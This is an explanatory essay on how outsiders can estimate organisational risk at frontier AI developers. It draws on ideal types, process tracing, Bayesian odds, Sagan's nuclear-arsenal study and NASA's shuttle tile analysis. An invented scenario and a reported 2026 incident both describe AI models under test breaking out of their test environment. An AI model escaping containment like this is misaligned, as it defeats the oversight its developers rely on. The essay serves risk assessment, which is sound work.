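# Evaluating organisational risk at AI developers from incomplete models of their processes

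## What an outsider can know about an AI developer and how to reason from it

Organisational risk at an AI developer is the chance of harm that comes from the developer's procedures, incentives, culture and allocation of decisions, rather than from the properties of its models. The subject matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Regulators, auditors, journalists, academics and the companies' own staff try to judge how large this risk is at a given company. None of them sees the whole organisation, so they reason from partial evidence, such as published policies and interviews with former employees.

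Research on AI safety has mostly focused on the models. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that the companies need study too, because a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards an accident. Methods for judging an organisation from incomplete evidence predate AI and come from sociology, engineering and political science.

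### How an organisation becomes a source of risk

In an invented case, a monitoring program at a developer flags at two in the morning on a Monday that a model under test has tried to connect to a machine outside its test environment. The engineer on duty files a ticket and gives it the middle grade, because the form reserves the top grade for faults that affect customers. The ticket goes to the infrastructure team, whose manager mistakes the problem for a network fault and puts it in Thursday's batch. The head of safety could stop the run with one message, but she does not read that queue, and the engineer does not know that the head of safety has that power. On Wednesday the model tries again and gets out of the test environment.

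Nobody in this story lied or broke a rule, and the alarm worked. The failure was in escalation, which means passing a warning to people with the authority to act on it. The same model would probably have done no harm at a company that sends such tickets straight to the head of safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) counts ambiguous decision authority among the sources of risk, although, unlike high voltage or a pathogen, it is not harmful in itself.

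Real accidents have followed a similar course. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had got used to handling small anomalies informally, and according to Barkett and colleagues, safety information inside the plant never reached the people who could have used it. They call this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of labour and the reporting lines block information without anybody hiding it. By contrast, the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol did get their warning to NASA, but they lost the argument. Years of slipped schedules and safe returns had shifted the burden of proof onto those who urged caution, so they had to show that the launch was unsafe. An assessor therefore has to find out both whether a warning arrives and what happens to it afterwards.

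Incentives cause much of the shift away from safety work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI researchers could learn from earlier disasters, argues that safety work looks like cost and delay, so effort moves towards making the product work better and accountability weakens in the process.

### Why nobody has the whole picture

Developers keep a great deal secret, some of it for good reason, since publishing details of how a model might help someone build a weapon could help people build one. They also run models the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of whole companies, lists internal research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

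Even if a developer gave a regulator all its files, the checklists and decision records wouldn't show which boxes matter and which ones staff tick from habit. The people who fill in the checklists know this, so the auditing proposal combines document review with interviews about how staff decide in practice. But each interviewee sees only part of the process. In the invented case, the engineer who knew about the ticket didn't know what powers the head of safety had, and the head of safety didn't know about the ticket. A chief executive mostly sees what other people have chosen to report. By the time the regulator had put these accounts together, the company might have merged two of the teams and released another model.

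### The evidence that does come out

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), developers themselves release most of the public information about their practices, by choice or under an obligation. Much of it is in published policies, especially safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached. A policy is better evidence of what the company wants others to believe it intends than of what it does. On some subjects, policies provide almost no evidence of conduct. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 8 of 12 developers scores of 10 per cent or less for what their frameworks contained on risk culture. Policies can also change without an announcement, as *Silent Revision* (2026) discusses, so a reader needs to know which version was in force on a given date.

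Company reports describe tests that the company ran and events that happened. They are biased because the people who report on whether a model is safe to release work for the company that wants to release it. An admission that hurts the company therefore deserves more weight, although a company may admit a small fault to draw attention away from a large one.

When a developer publishes nothing about a safety practice, it is hard to tell whether the developer follows it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents (models set up to carry out multi-step tasks with tools), uses "None found" where there is no public information about a safety practice and "None" only where its absence has been confirmed. An assessor who treats the two as the same will rate a company that hasn't disclosed a practice as low as one confirmed to lack it.

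Staff testimony reveals what documents leave out, but witnesses often suffer for giving it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries, between 1978 and 2020. The whistleblower faced retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of them. Half the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80 per cent made their last one to an outsider. So the people who speak in public are those willing to risk retaliation, and many have already argued their case inside and lost. They may be right, but colleagues who thought the decision reasonable seldom give interviews. Beri and Baker note that their sample is also biased, because it contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded.

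Leaks share that slant and add another, because the leaker chooses which documents to release. An email that looks damning may have had a reply that nobody leaked. If the leaker is anonymous, an outsider cannot easily ask what other documents there were.

Outside assessments should correct for all this, but they do so only partly. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early audits the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block an unfavourable result. Access matters too, because assessors who can only put questions to a model and read its answers find fewer problems than those who can examine its internals.

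The remaining source of evidence is incidents, such as the one at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment. A company cannot easily explain away an incident, and the investigation that follows may open records that would otherwise have stayed closed. But public databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports and over-represent incidents that drew attention, which may not be the most probable or most severe. Barkett and colleagues also concede that the full record of a company's drift exists only after the failure. Investigators then find the warnings the company ignored, but nobody compiles the ignored warnings at companies where nothing went wrong.

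### Ideal types

An ideal type is a deliberately simplified picture of a kind of organisation, used as a yardstick. The sociologist Max Weber set out the method in a 1904 essay on objectivity in the social sciences, *Die "Objektivität" sozialwissenschaftlicher und sozialpolitischer Erkenntnis*. He started from the premise that no description of even a small part of reality can be complete. Anyone describing it has to select, and it is better to do so openly. The scholar takes traits that appear in some cases and to varying degrees, exaggerates them, and joins them into one consistent picture. One of Weber's examples was the medieval "city economy", which was not an average of medieval towns and which no town ever matched. The historian compares a particular town with it and notes where the town fits and where it differs.

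"Ideal" here means that the thing exists as an idea, not that it is good. Weber remarked that there are ideal types of brothels as well as of religions, and one can also construct the ideal type of a reckless AI developer.

Two invented types of company illustrate this. In the stopping company, any employee can raise an alarm, one named person on each shift can halt a run, and nobody restarts it without evidence that the cause is gone. In the shipping company, the release date comes first, anyone who wants a delay must prove the need for it, and engineers switch off an alarm that has been wrong twice. A real developer will have features of both. For example, it may let a named person on each shift halt a run but make that person explain every lost day to the head of product. Comparing a developer with the two types helps an interviewer turn a vague worry about culture into a specific question,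 such as who has to answer for a false alarm. Accident researchers have long had a similar pair in high reliability theory, in which good organisation can prevent disaster, and normal accident theory, in which complex and tightly linked systems eventually fail regardless.

Weber also warned against mistaking an ideal type for the true nature of the thing, trimming the facts to fit it, or treating it as a force that causes events. Saying that a developer overruled an alarm because it is a "shipping company" explains nothing if it was given that label for overruling the alarm. A subtler mistake is to confuse the logical sense of "ideal" with the moral one. "Safety culture", for example, can start as a list of traits and gradually become a term of praise. An assessor who marks a developer down for being far from the "stopping company" type still needs to argue that this distance is dangerous.

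### Partial models

A partial model represents only some of an organisation's parts and the links between them. Unlike an ideal type, it has to be true of the particular company in everything it includes.

Suppose a warning must pass through four people to reach someone who can stop a run, and each person passes on nine warnings in ten (both figures are invented). If the four act independently, about 66 warnings in 100 arrive, since 0.9⁴ is 0.656. With only two people in the chain, 81 arrive. The model omits what the AI system can do and how the staff earn their bonuses, but it may still be adequate for a question about the length of the chain.

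A model can safely omit anything that would not change the answer, or whose effect runs in a known direction. This model ignores the engineer who phones a friend on the safety team, so its estimate of 66 is probably too low, but a shorter chain still delivers more warnings. An omission is dangerous when the missing factor changes the parts that the model includes. If engineers stop filing warnings because their earlier ones got lost, the first link in the chain depends on the last, and the true figure falls month by month while the model still gives 66.

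A sound answer about a part can also mislead when someone takes it for an answer about the company. The term for this in *Frontier AI Auditing* is abstraction error, and it comes in several forms:

- An auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal system runs elsewhere.
- The company adds a tool or loosens a filter after the test, and the result no longer applies.
- Each component passes on its own and the assembly fails.
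- The public interface has strong protection, and the servers that hold the model itself have less.

In each case the finding is correct, but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. One cause is that auditors find it easier to examine what is legible than what is risky. The proposal's modest remedy is for auditors to list the assumptions under which the part they examined can represent the whole.

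Some partial models produce a probability of disaster, as one did for the heat tiles of NASA's space shuttle. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, and for AI there is often little historical data to base them on.

### Case-based evidence and process tracing

Case-based evidence comes from the detailed study of single events or organisations. Statistical comparisons can reveal little about frontier developers because there are only a handful of them. Case studies, however, don't show how often failures occur. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study of three disasters, which they chose because the records were so full, and say the cases show how such failures work.

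The usual method for drawing conclusions from a single case is process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of hypotheses, often with close attention to the order of events. He teaches it through the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which somebody drugs a stable boy, a racehorse vanishes, and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead. Suspicion falls on a stranger named Simpson. The opium was in a dish of curried mutton, and only someone in Straker's household could have added the curry that hid the taste. If Simpson was behind the plot, he must have been involved in the dish, and he was not, so he can be ruled out.

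The curry is a hoop test for the case against Simpson, which a hypothesis must pass to stay in contention, although passing proves little. The same curry is a smoking gun for the rival idea that the plot began in Straker's household, meaning evidence that nearly proves a hypothesis when found but whose absence would not refute it. Collier calls a clue that only slightly favours one hypothesis a "straw in the wind", and the rare clue that confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others "doubly decisive".

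Someone might allege that the invented developer's head of safety knew about Monday's ticket and let the run continue. The hoop is that word of the ticket must have reached her before Wednesday. If the message logs contain no sign of that, the allegation is seriously weakened, though a telephone call would not appear in them. A message from her reading "seen it, carry on" would be a smoking gun. Few people write such messages, so failing to find one does not clear her.

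Which test a piece of evidence provides depends on what the assessor already knows. Whether the surgical knife Straker was carrying shows that he meant to injure the horse depends on how unusual it is for a trainer to own one. Similarly, an outsider who learns that a developer switched off a monitor for an afternoon cannot tell what that shows without knowing how often monitors go down for maintenance. Rival explanations may also both be true. The infrastructure manager could have misread the ticket and been under deadline pressure. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends using the tests together with later work that uses Bayes' rule to treat them as matters of degree.

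### Putting numbers on the evidence

In its odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

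Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that a company stops its tests when an alarm sounds. The outsider then learns that the company has published a rule requiring a stop, and that managers once overruled an alarm. The numbers here are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if the company stops | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Odds that it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1 to 1 |
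| Published stop rule | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 to 2 |
| One overruled alarm | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 to 2 |

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one third. The published rule moved the odds only a little, because many companies that would not stop also publish such rules. The absence of a rule would have moved them more, which makes publishing one a mild hoop test. On the same numbers, one in ten companies that would stop lack a rule, compared with four in ten that would not stop, a ratio of 1/4.

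The result is sensitive to the 0.2, which is above zero because careful companies also overrule alarms, some of them false. If they do so often enough to raise the figure to 0.4, the odds return to even. An outsider could get a firmer answer by finding out how many of the company's alarms are false.

The probabilities must also be those of *learning* about an event, so they depend on the biases of the sources. An overruled alarm is more likely to become known at a company whose staff talk freely to journalists than at one whose staff are afraid to. Some evidence that sounds damaging is almost uninformative. Barkett and colleagues admit that departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety policies fit a company sliding towards an accident and a company learning under difficult conditions equally well, so on their own these facts have a ratio near 1. The timing of revisions might distinguish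 the two, since a learning company should change its policy after new safety findings and a sliding one after a competitor's move.

Writing the numbers down also exposes overconfidence. Anyone who moves from even odds to 95 per cent has implicitly treated the evidence as 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

The ratio for each new piece of evidence must take account of the evidence already counted. Suppose two newspapers report the overruled alarm from the same leaked memo. Once the first report is out, the second is about as likely to appear whether or not the company generally stops, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at one third. An outsider who multiplies by 1/3 again gets odds of 1 to 6, or one chance in seven, and so cuts the probability by more than half without having learned anything new about the company.

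If the second newspaper had also found an employee who was in the room, its report would deserve some weight, mainly as a sign that the memo is genuine. A report of a different alarm, overruled on a different day, from someone with no link to the memo would deserve much more. Favourable evidence needs the same check, because an outside review that takes its test results from the company's own report adds no new results.

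## Ideal types tested on the US nuclear arsenal

Normal accident theory and high reliability theory are ideal types of hazardous organisation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan drew opposite predictions from the two theories and checked them against formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons. The archives recorded close calls the public had not known about, so his evidence was much fuller than what outsiders usually have about an AI developer.

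### The two types

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the accident at Three Mile Island. He held that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Sagan (2003) defines both terms in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a published debate with Kenneth Waltz. Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system affect one another in many unplanned ways that people cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that steps must follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag hung over the indicator lights for a valve, and the operators failed to notice that the valve was closed. The tag affected the reactor's cooling in a way nobody had planned for, and in a loosely coupled system somebody might have had time to lift it and see the lights.

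High reliability research began in the mid-1980s at Berkeley with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, and Karl Weick soon joined them, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They studied organisations that did dangerous work and seldom failed. US Navy aircraft carriers were especially puzzling because they performed very well despite the conditions described in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1998). Their crews were young and largely inexperienced, half of their officers left each year, and the working environment had to be rebuilt from scratch about every eighteen months.

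In *High reliability organizations* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Little summarises the features these researchers reported. Leaders put safety first and say so consistently. Independent channels back one another up, and the people closest to a danger have the authority to act on it. The organisation recruits for a culture of reliability, trains constantly and learns from near misses. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the researchers' account to five maxims: watch for weak signals, avoid extreme simplification, pay close attention to operations, stay resilient and defer to expertise.

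### Opposite predictions

Sagan added politics to Perrow's argument. In any large organisation some people care most about safety, while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their own promotion. The two ideal types lead to different expectations about the same practices.

| Practice | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Leaders can make safety the first priority | Safety competes with output and careers |
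| Adding backups | Independent backups catch single failures | Backups make the system harder to understand and can fail together |
| Giving authority to the front line | Staff near the danger respond faster and better | Complexity calls for local control, but tight coupling calls for central control |
| Building a strong culture | Shared discipline makes behaviour reliable | Loyalty breeds contempt for critics, and cover-ups |
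| Learning from mistakes | Near misses lead to corrections | Leaders blame operators, so operators stop reporting |

The arsenal was a hard test for the pessimistic theory because the United States had a highly professional military under strong civilian control, and everybody involved had reason to fear an accidental nuclear war. Sagan reasoned that if serious problems turned up even there, they would probably be worse in other countries.

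### What Sagan found

Several of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. When the crisis began, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a scheduled test. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the nine warheads and mistake the test for an attack. Both the deployment and the test followed normal procedure, but combining them created the danger, which is what Perrow meant by interactive complexity.

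On 28 October the command that watched for attacks on North America was told that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The control room learned the warning was false only when no explosion occurred. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba, and officers had mistaken it for a real one. Equipment meant to keep the warning system reliable had caused a false warning that officers had only minutes to check.

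The strongest evidence against the high reliability account comes from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. At the height of the crisis, officers there seriously breached the safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own. After the crisis there was an investigation, but somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had done. On the high reliability account, military discipline and local initiative should both have made the base safer, but the officers' initiative created the danger and loyalty led somebody to hide it.

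The United States had an early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, and the Strategic Air Command worried that if the radar went silent, the cause could be either a broken link or a Soviet attack. Sensors at the base were supposed to tell the two apart, but the command also wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead as a backup. The bomber belonged to the airborne alert force and therefore carried thermonuclear bombs. According to Sagan, nobody at headquarters or in the Pentagon imagined that it might crash and set one off, which would have looked exactly like the attack it was there to detect.

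The arrangement did help once, on the night of 24 November 1961. The command lost all its links to the warning radars at the same moment, but the crew above Thule could report that the base was still standing. The supposedly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado. In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan calls this kind of event a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables several safeguards.

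In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule. The crash contaminated the area with plutonium but did not cause a nuclear explosion. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* records that the United States ended its airborne alert the next day. Sagan found that civilians had forced this change and that the Strategic Air Command went on planning to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises, which suggests that the command itself had learned little from the accident.

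### How much the archives prove

Sagan judged the military less harshly than his cases might suggest. At the end of his book, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that it had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected. He blamed "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

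The near misses fit either theory. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that some readers will see luck in them and others will see effective defences. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is also only weak evidence that the arsenal was safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the arsenal had a 1 in 100 chance of such an explosion each year. The chance of having none in 45 years would be 0.99⁴⁵, or about 64 per cent. If the annual risk were ten times smaller, it would be about 96 per cent. The clean record therefore favours the safer arsenal by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

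The response to each incident is better evidence, because the theories differ sharply about how organisations respond. Sagan reports that the military did not change the relevant procedures after the incidents at Vandenberg and Malmstrom or the false warning about Tampa, and that it repeated many of the risky operations in a brief nuclear alert in October 1973. This is strong evidence against the claim that such organisations learn from near misses. It is weaker evidence that a catastrophe was bound to happen, since an organisation can learn badly and still have a low accident rate.

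La Porte and Rochlin objected that Sagan had wrongly presented their work as a rival to Perrow's. The Berkeley group had wanted to explain how some organisations did so well under conditions in which failure was always possible. Rochlin and colleagues open their article on aircraft carriers by granting that the idea of "normal" accidents seems well grounded in both experience and theory. The objection is fair to the early fieldwork, but it also makes that fieldwork less reassuring. If the research never implied that good organisation keeps accidents very rare, a company cannot cite it as evidence that good organisation will keep its own accidents very rare.

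### Reliability and safety

Leveson and colleagues think that both sides confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. High reliability theorists treat the two as the same, and Perrow defines accidents as failures, but an accident can happen when every part works. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software mistook a spurious signal from the legs for a landing and shut off the engines. It was normal for the legs to produce that signal as they unfolded, and the software did what its specification required.

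The United States wanted missiles that would always launch on a valid order and never otherwise. The officers at Malmstrom rigged their missiles, which improved reliability by making a launch more certain but also made an unauthorised launch possible. An AI developer can face the same conflict when an engineer gives an agent wider permissions so that it stops failing at its tasks.

They also doubt that the practices of carriers and air traffic control would work elsewhere. The Berkeley researchers had picked organisations for their good safety records, so their studies cannot show that the practices they observed produced those records. La Porte himself had described these organisations as having nearly full technical knowledge of their work and processes that hardly changed. The carriers were also operating in peacetime, so a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences.

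Even the celebrated rule that the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing depends on special conditions. The sailor can only call the landing off, which is almost always safe because there is little other traffic around. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from another runway. A developer could therefore let any employee halt a test run if halting it is harmless. Deciding to restart the run, or to cut off a model that a hospital is using, requires a wider view of the consequences.

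### Westrum's three cultures

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisational cultures into three types by how information flows through them. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide for software teams, describes the pathological type as oriented towards power, the bureaucratic type towards rules and the generative type towards performance. In a pathological organisation, people hoard information to use in power struggles and punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic one, news travels through standard channels and often stops at a department's boundary. In a generative one, people ask who needs the information now and cross departmental lines to deliver it. The ticket that waited for Thursday's batch in the invented case fits the bureaucratic type, and the altered evidence at Malmstrom fits the pathological type.

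Westrum also ranked the ways organisations respond to a sign of trouble: suppressing it, isolating the person who raised it, explaining it away in public, fixing the single instance, fixing every similar instance, or looking for the underlying cause. He gives Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts as one example of looking for the underlying cause. After a urologist raised doubts about two diagnoses, the hospital checked 279 prostate biopsies and found 20 errors. It then announced that consultants would audit about 6,000 more and wrote 88,000 letters to patients.

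An outsider who counts incidents can misjudge a hospital like that. Amy Edmondson compared nursing units and found about ten times as many reported errors in the most open unit as in the least open. Westrum thinks much of the difference was in reporting rather than in the errors themselves. By the same logic, a developer that publishes twenty incidents may be safer than one that publishes two. But Westrum concedes that there is little proof of a link between culture and actual safety. One study of intensive care found lower mortality where staff cooperated better, but a follow-up did not confirm it.

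### Applying the types to AI developers

By 2023 people concerned with AI risk were using Perrow's theory to explain why accidents at developers would be hard to avoid, and recommending high reliability practices to limit them. Large models fit his concept of interactive complexity well, since even the people who train them cannot fully explain how they work. In one early accident, researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when a mistake in a code clean-up reversed the sign of the reward. The model was trained overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the run.

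The coupling is less uniform. A developer can usually stop a training run, though it loses time and money by doing so, but it cannot recall a model that somebody has stolen and copied. So even a developer that accepts Perrow's pessimism can still try to keep small accidents from spreading.

High reliability practices are harder to transfer. Some developers have planned to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Before every step, somebody has to ask whether the next model is safe to run, and an indefinite halt has to be a real possibility. Ordinary features of a company work against this:

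- A manager who halts a project has a team with nothing to do, and staff who do not know what a pause means for their jobs will press for a restart.
- Researchers who think the pause is foolish can leave and continue the work at a competitor.
- Engineers who have met many pointless safety rules learn to get round the useful ones too.

Changing a culture also takes years. A hospital group in Iowa that adopted high reliability methods reported a large fall in serious safety events over about eight years. Hospital staff can see the harm when a patient dies of an error, but the warning signs at an AI developer may be much less obvious. An AI developer's products also change far faster than a hospital's.

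### What shows from outside

A reader can identify some features of the types from a developer's published documents, such as whether the company has a senior safety official outside the product line, who on paper may halt a run, and which safeguards it lists. Little notes that Weick and Sutcliffe's maxims leave out several such arrangements, including the independent safety executive. The omission matters to outsiders, who can check a reporting line much more easily than they can check whether managers attend to weak signals.

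Documents do not show whether the arrangements work. A company may list three monitors that all rely on the same underlying model and miss the same things, just as the telephone lines to Thule shared a relay station. A rule that anyone may stop a run is weak evidence until somebody has used it, and only staff are likely to know what happened to that person afterwards. Leaders' statements are even weaker evidence. NASA managers said that safety came first while issuing screensavers that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline.

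The flow of bad news is the hardest feature to observe. A messenger who is punished may go to the press or to court, but one who is ignored usually leaves no public trace. Even higher authorities could not see what had happened at Malmstrom, and Sagan had to reconstruct it from archives decades later.

### When a type becomes a description

Perrow's own work shows how easily an ideal type can be mistaken for a description of real systems. He placed whole industries on a chart of complexity and coupling, with nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner. Leveson and colleagues note that commercial aircraft seldom crash, while mining, which sits fairly low on the chart, has long been very dangerous. They also note that engineers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping planes well apart. Perrow admitted in a footnote that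 he might have inferred the complexity of some systems from how often they had accidents. The chart cannot explain accidents in any system whose complexity he inferred that way.

Someone who labels a developer "pathological" after a bad incident may read every later silence as suppression, while someone who labels it "high reliability" may read the same silence as a sign that nothing went wrong. The pessimistic label can also become an excuse, because managers who believe accidents are inevitable have less reason to pay for preventing them.

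An ideal type is safer to use when the assessor applies it to one activity and one hazard. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme covers only keeping submarine hulls watertight and recovering from flooding. In the 45 years before Leveson and colleagues wrote, the Navy lost no submarine under the programme to a failure of hull integrity, though it had losses of other kinds. Calling the whole submarine service a high reliability organisation would have hidden those other losses.

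Leveson and colleagues would replace the general types with a model of the particular organisation, covering who must enforce each safety limit, what information they need and which pressures weaken that enforcement over time. They built one for NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. In the model, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because hurried work had to be redone. It also made the design much less safe.

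## A partial model of NASA and the Space Shuttle's heat tiles

NASA had received a much smaller model of this kind almost twenty years earlier. In December 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, and her graduate student Paul Fischbeck sent the agency an estimate of the chance that failing heat tiles would destroy a space shuttle. They attributed part of that risk to how NASA managed the technicians who glued the tiles on. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up because of a hole in its heat shield, so the model can be compared with a real disaster.

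After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, NASA invited Paté-Cornell to study some part of the shuttle. She passed over the rubber seals that had failed on that flight because she expected NASA to work on them exhaustively anyway. As Ruvinsky reports in *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (2003), she wanted to "try to get the next one". She chose the tiles after talking to astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office, who were worried about them.

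### Tiles, debris and zones

More than 20,000 tiles protected the shuttle's aluminium skin from the heat of re-entry. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell describes how she and Fischbeck overlaid the damage maps from the first 33 flights and found a pattern of hits under the right wing. The external tank, which fed the engines during launch, had a fuel line running along that side, and small pieces of the tank's foam insulation had come loose where the line joined it.

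For the model itself they divided the shuttle's surface into zones. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1994), in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, list four probabilities for the tiles in each zone:

1. that a tile comes off, because debris hits it or because the bond is poor
2. that neighbouring tiles follow once the first has gone
3. that heat burns through the skin, given the size of the bare patch
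4. that a burn-through at that point destroys a critical system underneath

Together these gave about a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight of losing the shuttle and its crew because of tile failure. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, put that at roughly a tenth of the shuttle's total risk. About 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the tile risk, so an average tile in that group carried about 32 times the risk of an average tile elsewhere. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas, since the danger also depended on where debris struck and what lay beneath the shuttle's skin.

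The concentration of risk in a critical group of tiles mattered because NASA's procedures required a detailed inspection of only 10 per cent of the tiles before each flight. Inspectors who chose tiles at random would cover about 10 per cent of the risk, while those who chose only from the critical group would cover about 57 per cent. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended checking the bond of the most critical tiles and reinforcing the insulation on the tank and the boosters. They computed that such improvements could cut the tile risk by about 70 per cent.

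### From the glue to the managers

If a technician lets the glue dry before pressing a tile into place, the tile may still pass the standard test, a pull of ten pounds per square inch, and then come off when debris hits it. Paté-Cornell found several reasons for such errors at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where technicians maintained the tiles. Tile technicians earned a little less than machinists, so experienced ones tended to leave for other jobs. Those who stayed were under pressure to finish quickly for the next flight, and at least one had started spitting in the glue to make it cure faster, which could weaken the bond. According to *Paul Fischbeck's Study Alerted NASA that Disaster Could Result*, in Carnegie Mellon Today, the best check for a loose tile was a "wiggle test" that only experienced technicians learned to do. When those technicians left for better pay, NASA therefore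 lost some of its best inspectors as well as some of its best gluers.

The link between NASA's centres was also weak. Kennedy looked after the tiles, while Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the tank whose foam was hitting them. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that only a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a missing tile revealed the connection between the two problems.

Paté-Cornell learned much of this by visiting the technicians and watching them work, which outsiders can rarely do at an AI developer.

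### The system-action-management framework

In *The SAM Framework*, Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996) developed this approach into a general method called SAM (system, action and management). Classical risk analysis calculated the risk of a plant or vehicle from its physical parts, without explicitly connecting how a part performed to the organisation behind it. In a companion paper, Paté-Cornell and Murphy trace the method to studies of the tiles, the accident on the Piper Alpha oil platform, and the risks to patients under anaesthesia.

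The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* illustrates the three levels with a ship that runs aground after losing propulsion. At the first level, the analyst works out the physical sequence in which the engine stops, the ship drifts and strikes the bottom, and oil escapes. The second level adds human actions that made those steps more likely, such as poor maintenance or clumsy handling of the drifting ship. The third level covers the managers, who set the maintenance budget and choose the crew.

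In simplified form, with a vertical bar for "given", the calculation is:

P(failure) = Σ P(event) × P(action | management) × P(failure | event, action)

The sum runs over every combination of an initiating event and a human action. Management appears only in the middle term, because managers affect the hardware mainly by changing what their staff are likely to do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that debris hits a critical tile on 10 per cent of flights. Technicians in a hurry have bonded 4 per cent of these tiles poorly. A hit destroys the shuttle 20 per cent of the time if the tile is poorly bonded, and 0.2 per cent of the time if it is sound. Managers then give the technicians more time, and the share of poorly bonded tiles falls to 2 per cent.

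| Debris hits a tile whose bond is | Chance of loss before | Chance of loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.00080 | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.00040 |
| Sound | 0.1 × 0.96 × 0.002 = 0.00019 | 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.00020 |
| Total | 0.00099 | 0.00060 |

Halving the share of poor bonds lowers the risk from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,700. The reduction is only 40 per cent because debris hits sometimes destroy well-bonded tiles too. Halving the number of debris hits would have halved the risk. At NASA, Kennedy was responsible for the first remedy and Marshall for the second, so a calculation that covered both centres could compare the two.

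The middle term is the hardest to estimate. The National Academies reject the rule that people cause 80 per cent of the risk and equipment 20 per cent, which some analysts use to avoid making the estimate. An analyst who investigates far enough can trace almost any failure to somebody's decision, and the true proportion varies widely from one system to another. The rule can also lead analysts to count a maintenance error twice, once as a human failing and again as the technical fault it caused.

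### What NASA did with the report

NASA raised the technicians' pay, and Kennedy used the map of critical tiles to decide which to inspect first. Paté-Cornell also heard that Marshall had reinforced the foam on the tank, according to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003). But managers at Johnson Space Center in Houston, which set the maintenance procedures, concluded that the report gave them no reason to change anything. NASA never developed an effective way to test the bond without damaging it, and astronauts in orbit still could not repair a gap in the heat shield.

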